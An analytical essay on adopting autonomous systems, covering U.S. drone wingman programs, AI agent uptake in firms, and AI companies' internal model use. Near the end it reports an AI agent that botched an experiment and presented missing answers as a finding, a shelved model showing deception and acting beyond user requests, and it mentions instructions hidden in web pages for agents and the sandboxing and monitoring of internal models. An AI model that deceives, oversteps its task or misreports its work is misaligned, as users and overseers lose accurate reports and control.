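The most advanced drones the American services are now buying are wingmen for fighter pilots, which the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes large, jet-powered drones that could attack aircraft and ground targets, jam radars and gather intelligence. Human pilots would direct the drones' software.

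In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, and Anduril, a newer defence company, to develop competing designs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reports that the original goal was to have more than 100 delivered or on order by 2029.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts, four months early. Together they are to build at least 150 drones by the end of the decade, and the service eventually wants about 1,000. The price is classified, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* quotes the officer in charge as saying it meets or beats the goal of one-third the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. A General Atomics prototype had crashed in April, and test flights resumed about six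 weeks later with a software fix.

The Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, a supplier will receive its full licence fee only if operators' feedback and the software's performance justify it. The people who must rely on the machine therefore have some influence over what their service pays for, which Shadow crews and Apache pilots never had.

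Production began soon afterwards. By the end of July the first Anduril drone built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had started manufacturing (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In October General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help meet what Trevithick (2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*) called surging Air Force demand over the next six years.

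The Navy has moved more slowly. TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based ‘Loyal Wingman’ Drone Development Suddenly Pushes Forward* describes a wait-and-see approach that put the MQ-25 tanker first. In a 2025 interview for TWZ's *F/A-XX Next Generation Naval Fighter Selection Could Still Happen*, the admiral commanding the Navy's air forces called the tanker "the key that unlocks manned-unmanned teaming" on carriers. Part of the tanker's appeal to him was that it would free crewed jets from refuelling other aircraft, which takes up 20 to 30 percent of Super Hornet flights from carriers.

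By September 2025 the Navy had hired Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman to produce conceptual designs for a carrier wingman, and Lockheed Martin to work on the control system, according to a Navy slide reported by Breaking Defense (2025). *Navy Seeks Carrier-Based Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a year later the Navy asked industry for information about two prototypes that could take off from and land on carriers with up to 10,000 pounds of external weapons. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Looking To Field ‘Surrogate’ CCAs As Program Begins* reports that the Navy wants substitute drones to practise with while it develops its own.

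Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, argue that the Navy is asking for what the X-47B was designed to offer: long range, a heavy weapons load and the ability to operate in heavily contested airspace. The comparison is fair for the mission but less certain for the design, because external weapons would make the aircraft somewhat less stealthy. The Navy issued its request for information 13 years after the X-47B first landed on a carrier, and the request does not commit it to buying anything.

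### Is a wingman a break with the past?

For now, the drone wingman looks like a sustaining innovation. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving high-level directives to an Anduril drone in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Steckler also thinks that flying these drones in small numbers beside crewed fighters "largely extends an existing paradigm". In 2016 Rear Admiral Manazir described much the same arrangement for the Navy's F-35s.

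Grant ended his study of drone programs with two futures for the Air Force. In one, crewed fighters remain central and uncrewed assistants take over burdensome tasks. In the other, fighters are one part of a larger system, and nobody assumes the fighter pilot is at the top. The current program fits the first future. If pilots' culture had been the main obstacle to combat drones, one would expect their resistance to give way for a drone that keeps a pilot in command.

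Lower cost and greater need would lead to the same result, however. A wingman costs under $30 million, while the Navy allowed roughly $75 million for each of its carrier drones in 2012. The software has improved since then, and Chinese air defences have made the need harder to dispute. Larger drones can also carry bigger computers and more sensors than FPV drones. Steckler expects the Anduril wingman to soon have the computing power and sensors for capable autonomy, while small drones still need significant breakthroughs.

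The scale of the program could still make it disruptive. A thousand drones at $30 million each would cost $30 billion, enough to buy about 330 F-35s at the price the Air Force's goal implies. The Air Force first imagined the next version as a stealthy, high-end aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'* reports that the Air Force reconsidered after wargames suggested large numbers of cheap drones would be more valuable in a Pacific war. This goes against the services' usual preference for a few sophisticated aircraft.

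Wingman is also the job in which new fighter pilots learn their trade. If drones fill those places, the service will need fewer junior pilots and will have to find another way to train the leaders who direct the drones. The Air Force describes the drones as an addition to its fighters, so this has not happened. If it bought drones in place of fighters, or regularly flew combat missions without a crewed aircraft in the lead, that would be good evidence that the resistance had given way.

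### What a major war would change

Steckler wrote his August 2026 report partly to work out which of his eight barriers to autonomous drones would survive a total war with an adversary such as China.

| Barrier | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|
| Politics | Among the first to fall, with budgets passing quickly |
| Bureaucratic process | Speeds up along with politics |
| Cultural inertia | Causes trouble early, then yields as the consequences become real |
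| Technical problems | Benefit from more money and talent, but the hardest may remain |
| Testing | Speeds up, but commanders still insist on some minimum of safety and reliability |
| Industrial capacity | Grows, but high labour costs and missing parts remain |
| Integration | Still takes time, because units need new training, doctrine and supply chains |
| Oversight | Some approvals speed up, but humans keep authority over the use of force |

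The industrial limits are the clearest. The United States depends on China for drone batteries, rare earth minerals and many of the simpler chips, and Ukraine has tried for years to do without Chinese parts and still cannot. Training and supply take time even for proven machines. In May 2023 the United States agreed to let Ukraine receive F-16 fighters, but the first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could use them consistently.

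These are forecasts, based on Ukraine and the Second World War. American wars since 1945 have not threatened the country's survival, and they changed the military much more slowly. In Iraq, the services took years to supply vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs despite urgent requests from the field, and hundreds of people died because of the delay. Steckler's expectation that culture would yield therefore applies to a war the country might lose, and is little help in predicting the effect of a smaller one.

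He also describes a delay that is hard to blame on anyone's threatened status. In 2013 the Army began developing a replacement for its physical fitness test, which included push-ups and a two-mile run, and it settled on one in June 2025. Since that change took 12 years, a slow drone program is weak evidence that pilots were holding it back.

### How much testing and oversight to keep

Steckler wants the Pentagon to accept more risk in what it buys and tries, but to modernize testing and oversight rather than remove them. His main reason is that soldiers will not use machines they distrust. Replicator rushed to buy the Switchblade, a small drone that crashes into its target. Earlier testing had not prepared the drone for Ukraine's heavy jamming, and it performed poorly there. The THAAD missile-defence system failed repeatedly after testing began in 1995, and its manufacturer told Congress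 that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army did not field it until 2008.

The case for speed is also strong. Steckler accepts that when a country is fighting for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. The Pentagon's procedures suit aircraft that take 20 years to develop, but AI software changes in weeks. The LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, was fielded faster. Its small manufacturer won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later.

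An invented example can show when testing is worth the delay. Suppose a new system would save five lives a month if it works, but has a one-in-five chance of a serious hidden fault that a year of testing would find. Skipping the test would have a four-in-five chance of saving 60 lives, or 48 on average. It would be worth the risk only if the fault would kill fewer than 240 people, since a fifth of 240 is also 48. If testers could find the fault in two weeks, skipping the test would save only about two lives on average, and the break-even point would fall to about ten deaths.

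Ukraine's attitude is therefore reasonable for a cheap, disposable drone. A failure in a drone that flies beside crewed jets or chooses targets near civilians could do far more damage. The example also suggests that faster testing can bring most of the benefit of skipping tests. Steckler proposes more testing staff, simulated environments, and specialists who attack a system as an enemy would, by feeding it false data or deceiving its sensors. The 2025 cuts to the testing office make all of this harder.

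Rules on the use of force also affect speed. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, so commanders can shorten the wait a great deal without giving the decision to a machine. Steckler would allow full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile aimed at a city. He would keep humans responsible for decisions that weigh civilian deaths, because he fears that handing those over would make wars easier to start and harder to keep from escalating. Current Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders a lot of room to interpret it.

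The argument for skipping tests is weaker in peacetime, because a delay in approving a weapon leads to no deaths unless a war begins first. There is a stronger case for preparing early, since training, doctrine and supply chains take years to build and there may not be that much time in a war. The Pentagon can do much of that work now with the drones it already trusts.

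## Do professional identity and distrust slow AI agents in firms?

AI agents are AI models that use tools such as a browser, a code editor or company software to carry out multi-step tasks. They can do work that programmers, doctors and lawyers spent years learning, so these professionals might resist them as some pilots resisted drones. Firms also face market pressure, which Edward Luttwak thought peacetime militaries lack. By late 2026 many American firms used AI, but far fewer relied on agents.

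### What the adoption figures count

In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The 53 percent includes people who only ask a chatbot to tidy an email every few months. Daily use was highest in technology (44 percent), finance (29 percent) and professional services (24 percent), and ranged from 8 to 17 percent in the other seven industries.

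The Census Bureau asks businesses, rather than workers, about AI use in the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25.0 percent of US establishments, with computing and publishing firms above 60 percent. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers "any business function", so the older, lower figures are not comparable. In May 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) put use at 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail.

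Firm size explains part of the gap between the two surveys, because most firms are small and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the start of the year, but that those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Two-thirds of those firms used it only to help people with their tasks.

The consulting firm McKinsey asks about agents directly in its survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. In the survey, 37 percent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80 percent said AI made them personally more productive.

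| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Census Bureau, reported December 2026 | Establishments that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue who say the company is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
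| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | The same, at smaller companies | 22% |

McKinsey's figures for agents may be too high. About 44 percent of respondents to its questions about their own AI use were top executives, who may know their company's plans better than its daily practice.

There is little sign in the figures that big, established organizations resist AI the most. Large companies' use of agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while smaller companies' use stayed flat. Large companies have more money and technical staff, so their lead does not prove that they have more open cultures. Lichtenberg also reports that business use of AI was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months before. If employees were quietly blocking AI, firms would probably have fallen short of their predictions.

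### What colleagues think of people who use AI

Programmers can lose standing with other programmers by using AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of code, and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers thought the code just as good but rated the author's competence 9 percent lower. The penalty was 13 percent for women and 6 percent for men. A year after the large technology company in the study introduced an AI coding assistant, only 41 percent of nearly 29,000 software engineers there had tried it.

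The experiment shows that engineers had a reason to avoid the tool or hide their use of it, but not how much of the low uptake came from that reason. The assistant was also much weaker than the agents of late 2026, and some engineers probably tried an early version and found it unhelpful.

Doctors judge each other similarly. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, had 276 clinicians read about a doctor who used no generative AI, relied on it as the main aid to a decision, or used it to check a conclusion. The clinicians rated the doctor who relied on it as the least skilled. They rated the doctor who used it as a check higher, but still below the one who used none. Army aviators, too, found the drone easier to accept as the helicopter's assistant. But the clinicians may be partly right, since a doctor who needs a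 chatbot to reach a diagnosis may well be less skilled than one who does not.

Professionals may also lose skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a doctor who objects to the AI on these grounds is protecting patients as well as a professional identity.

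Fear of losing one's job does not seem to keep people away from AI. Gallup finds that frequent users are twice as likely as others to fear that it will displace them. People may become afraid after seeing what AI can do, or use it because they already fear falling behind. Either way, a threatened worker in a firm often has good reason to learn to use AI, whereas a threatened fighter pilot could hope that the military would not buy the drone.

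### Do people abandon a machine after seeing it fail?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this kind of distrust its usual name. Participants could stake their pay on forecasts by a person or a statistical model. Those who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person, because they lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes. In 2018 the same researchers found that people chose an imperfect model far more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

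Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that laypeople gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. This is what one would expect if expertise makes people defend their own judgment, though experts usually have better reasons than laypeople to rely on themselves.

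*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 earlier studies with about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI only when they believed that it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need to fit an individual's circumstances. They may therefore welcome AI for detecting fraud but still want a human doctor. Much apparent prejudice against machines could then be a belief about the task, and beliefs about what AI can do change as it improves.

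Experiments with doctors illustrate how much the task matters. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Access to GPT-4, then a leading model, hardly helped: the median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have stuck to their own diagnoses, or used the chatbot like a search engine without giving it the whole case. In a 2025 trial by many of the same researchers, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 did score higher. Both trials used a model now several generations old.

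### How much autonomy users grant

Records of what people let agents do are better evidence of reliance than survey answers about hypothetical machines. The AI company Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its products, including its coding agent Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users turned on automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used the agent at least 750 times did so in more than 40 percent.

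Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work alone and stepping in when something looked unusual. This looks like calibrated trust. But the comparison may overstate the effect of experience, because people who distrusted Claude Code would have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

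The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were gradually allowing the agent to do things it could already do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, concludes that the freedom users grant agents "lags behind what they can handle".

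That conclusion relies on an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that Claude could complete tasks that would take a person about five hours. The study notes that the two times measure different things, because an agent may finish in minutes a task that takes a person five hours. METR's estimate also refers to tasks that the model completes about half the time. Under the reliance rule for soldiers and their machines, people should not hand over a task at those odds if a wrong result would do serious harm, so some of the lag is reasonable caution.

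By mid-2026 many programmers seemed to trust their coding agents too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests and began a quarter of interactive sessions with those requests switched off. But most requests concern routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they saved their attention for decisions about what to build. Anthropic, which profits when agents run longer, published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check.

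### Who decides what an agent may do

In August 2026 Anthropic made that automatic check the default for individuals and small teams, but left it optional for large organizations so that their administrators could review it. Anthropic planned to change the default for large organizations within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to notify their administrators before doing so. In the armed forces, too, a commander's permission can lag behind what operators are willing to do.

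Workers can often use a chatbot without anyone's permission. Bonney and colleagues found that employees sometimes used AI for their work in firms that had not formally adopted it. An agent usually needs access to files, accounts or software that only the firm can grant. That probably helps explain why 47 percent of McKinsey's respondents said their companies were scaling chatbots throughout the business, while only about 20 percent said the same of agents. The difference also fits a cultural explanation, because a chatbot helps a professional while an agent may replace part of the job. But chatbots are also older and cheaper and can do less damage, which could account for some of the difference.

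Support from managers seems to matter a great deal. Gallup reports that in organizations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Only 36 percent strongly agree. But managers may be more supportive where AI is already useful, so more support would not necessarily raise use by as much. Only 26 percent of employees say their organization has communicated a clear plan for AI, which suggests inattention more than hostility.

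### New tools in the old workflow

Most firms have fitted AI into existing work. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees in organizations using AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization worked. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how they collaborate. According to *AI at Work, Quantified*, a report on an earlier Gallup poll, people were most likely to use AI when it fitted the way they already worked.

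Tinkoff and colleagues think this habit costs firms money. They define "high performers" as respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of their company's operating profit and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the group has only 92 members, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganizing. The survey also cannot show whether redesign produced the profits or whether firms already succeeding with AI had the money to reorganize.

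Firms can resist redesigning workflows for practical reasons unrelated to professional identity. Changing a workflow takes staff time, interrupts work that customers depend on, and may have to be done again when the next model arrives. Horowitz's theory covers this case, since AI tools require little money at first but may require a lot of reorganization. A firm can therefore buy the tools quickly but reorganize slowly, even if no staff object.

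High-status workers seem to save the most time with AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 9 percent of workers said AI saved them eight hours a week or more, accounting for over half of all the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. If high-status professionals were the main source of resistance, they would probably report the least benefit. Some of their advantage may come from having office jobs that suit AI and the freedom to choose how they work.

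### Reliability, liability, security and cost

Agents still fail at much of the work firms would like to give them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results by the standard they apply to employees' work. In October 2026 the best two models met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

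A score of 65 percent is too low for a firm that wants to leave the task to an AI agent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. An employee who did not check the setup might have published the mistake.

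Newer models did not change the result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organization with its own tastes, so other firms might find more that agents can do. Its staff were also grading models that might replace them, but they did hand over work when a model was good enough. In October they dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is the best evidence that unreliability is the main brake, because the same people accepted AI for one task and rejected it for others.

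Liability makes the remaining mistakes more expensive. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about fares from its website's chatbot. The professional or the firm pays in such cases, so a lawyer has a reason other than pride to check every citation by hand.

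Agents also create security problems that chatbots do not. An agent that can edit files and send messages can do harm by doing so, and someone can hide instructions for it in a web page or document that it reads. Anthropic markets the automatic check as safer than approving each action, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to a company's live systems.

Cost slows some firms too. In McKinsey's survey, 20 percent of respondents said that operating costs had limited their company's use of AI. The share was highest in technology, at 25 percent, and high performers were about three times as likely as others to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents. Cost therefore mostly limits firms that already use agents heavily, and does not explain why other firms have barely begun.

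### Programmers who gave agents their own work

Some of the fastest adoption has come from programmers handing over the work that defines their profession. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, did something similar with the program that runs its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub built the new version, which has more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. He also estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

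Neither company is typical. Anthropic bought Bun in late 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot, so both had a commercial interest in success and better access to the tools than most firms. A rewrite is also unusually well suited to agents because the old program shows what the new one must do.

Other evidence suggests that this enthusiasm is more widespread. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Among McKinsey's respondents at technology companies, 31 percent said their company was scaling agents in software engineering, compared with about 10 percent of all respondents. When METR tried to compare professional programmers' work with and without AI, between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study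 because they did not want to do them without AI.

### Why programmers differed from pilots

Programmers can check an agent's work quickly. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes and checking an agent's attempt takes c minutes. A correct attempt saves T − c minutes, and a wrong one wastes c minutes because the person must then do the task anyway. By the reliance rule, using the agent saves time on average when its chance of being right is greater than c/T.

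If a one-hour programming task takes 15 minutes to check, an agent saves time on average when it is right more than a quarter of the time. If a one-hour legal memo takes 50 minutes to check, because someone must read every case it cites, the agent must be right more than 83 percent of the time. These times are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that checking catches every error. But programmers can run automated tests and undo bad changes, so they can sensibly use agents that a lawyer should refuse. A strike drone is harder still to check because a strike can't be undone.

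A programmer can also try an agent on a small job and drop it the next day. Pilots had to wait for a military service to spend years and billions of dollars on an aircraft, and their opinion of it had to pass through committees first. Programmers' trust could therefore follow the agent's performance, as F-16 pilots' trust did when they learned to accept their collision-avoidance system.

Identity probably matters too, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Programmers have long automated parts of their own work, and someone who directs agents still decides what the software should do, but earlier programmers did defend their status. John Backus led the IBM team that built Fortran, which in the 1950s let people write programs in something closer to ordinary mathematics. He later recalled that many programmers of the time saw themselves as a priesthood guarding secrets and scorned plans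 to open their work to outsiders. They lost the argument once the programs Fortran produced ran nearly as fast as those an expert wrote by hand.

Agents also often help some programmers and hurt others. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers overall. A senior engineer who directs agents keeps the interesting decisions and may need fewer juniors, as an experienced fighter pilot might with drone wingmen. Beginners who lose their chance to learn have little say over which tools a firm buys.

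### Firms that adopt too early

Enthusiasm can mislead people about how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time. It made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The programmers' mistaken belief is more worrying, because many surveys, including McKinsey's and Gallup's, depend on people's own estimates of their productivity.

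Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how this can affect a whole firm. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Kuo described a similar error in the British army's tank brigades of the 1930s.

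Companies also talk about AI's effects more confidently than the results justify. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 percent said it had. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become much less capable over those five months, so the totals may depend more on which explanation companies found convenient, or on a few large announcements.

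Managers who want to look modern can also press their staff to use AI. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reports that bosses now consider AI use in appraisals, and that most ordinary workers do not think AI has shortened their day. An employee whose appraisal depends on using AI has a reason to use it where it does not help and to keep quiet about its mistakes. Army squadrons had a similar reason to report progress with the Shadow drone.

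## Do AI companies' own cultures slow or speed their agents?

The companies that build AI agents should be the least likely to resist them. A contractor built the Navy's X-47B, officials in Washington decided what to buy, and the pilots whose skills a strike drone might have replaced had little to gain from its success. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the people who build a new model are usually its first users, and they gain standing when it does well.

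In Wilson's terms, such a company's core task is to build better models. An agent that speeds up this work is a sustaining innovation, even when it takes over much of what the company's programmers used to do. An AI company also loses more by waiting than the Navy did, because the Navy has no competitor for its carriers. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that led Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so a company that paused for a few months could fall behind.

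Both companies nevertheless held back working models in 2026, mostly from customers and the public. A company can continue using a model internally at full speed while delaying its release.

### How the builders came to delegate

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews in August 2025. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, but more than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, mattered little or bored them, and gave Claude harder ones as its results proved reliable. One compared this to using a map app first for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute.

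Some of the engineers felt the loss that Clark described among naval officers. One, who had programmed for 25 years, said that feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. The engineers used the agent anyway, which suggests that a threat to identity slows adoption much less when the work brings other rewards.

Those answers concern models that are now several generations old. By February 2026, Claude had written the code for Anthropic's Cowork tool, and OpenAI's staff had used early versions of their latest model to find faults in its training. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports claims that Cowork built itself and that OpenAI's model helped to train itself, but both claims exaggerate, because people directed the work.

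Staff surveys are a weak guide to how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such speedups badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence.

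According to wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, a document that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025 reports that the heaviest users on its staff estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. wunan does not believe these estimates, partly because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Staff at an AI company may also overestimate their speed-up because they are assessing their own product.

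Faster coding also has a limited effect on research as a whole. Kwa, a METR researcher who has analysed Anthropic's figures for code output, points out that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, no speed-up in coding can raise output past a fixed limit. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, for example, an agent that did all of it instantly could at most double the researcher's output, because the other half of the work would remain.

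### How much faster Anthropic became

METR made a more direct measurement, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, studied employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had on average from March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

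The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI does best. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

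Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes its cause. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which progress depends on research labour L, human or artificial, and on computing power for experiments C:

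progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If AI doubles L and the company doubles C to keep up, progress doubles, because the two exponents add up to 1. If the company had left C alone, progress would have risen by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI's help with the research would account for a little under half of the gain. Tadepalli also puts its share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments.

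Tadepalli's correction matters less for the question of culture than for forecasts, because a company that buys more computers when AI gives its researchers more to test is adapting to the new way of working. In Horowitz's theory, adoption takes both money and internal change, and Anthropic seems to have supplied both within about a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. But Anthropic also had many other reasons to adopt quickly, including the best access to the tools and a staff of programmers, so we can't tell from its speed how much its culture contributed.

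### Used inside, not released

The clearest case of a model deployed internally but not externally is one that Anthropic calls "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding, agents' work and generating data, and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, but had no plan to release it. The company said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, so Model 2 is not evidence of a brake. It does show that a company can use a model for much of its work without releasing it to customers.

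One result is that outsiders misjudge the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. That argument fails once internal models are included. He was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, had not expected the acceleration.

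OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments). Before internal deployment, it tests whether a model behaves as intended, then monitors it closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers. Keeping a model in-house therefore removes most of the danger from malicious customers but none of the danger from the model itself, and staff may give an internal agent access to systems that no customer could reach.

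### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's hesitation began with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 the company slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it did. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

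On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had earlier called the model state of the art in software engineering, science and several other fields, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI held the model back because of its behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. It did worse than the previous model on two tests, of staying within its authorized task and of reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

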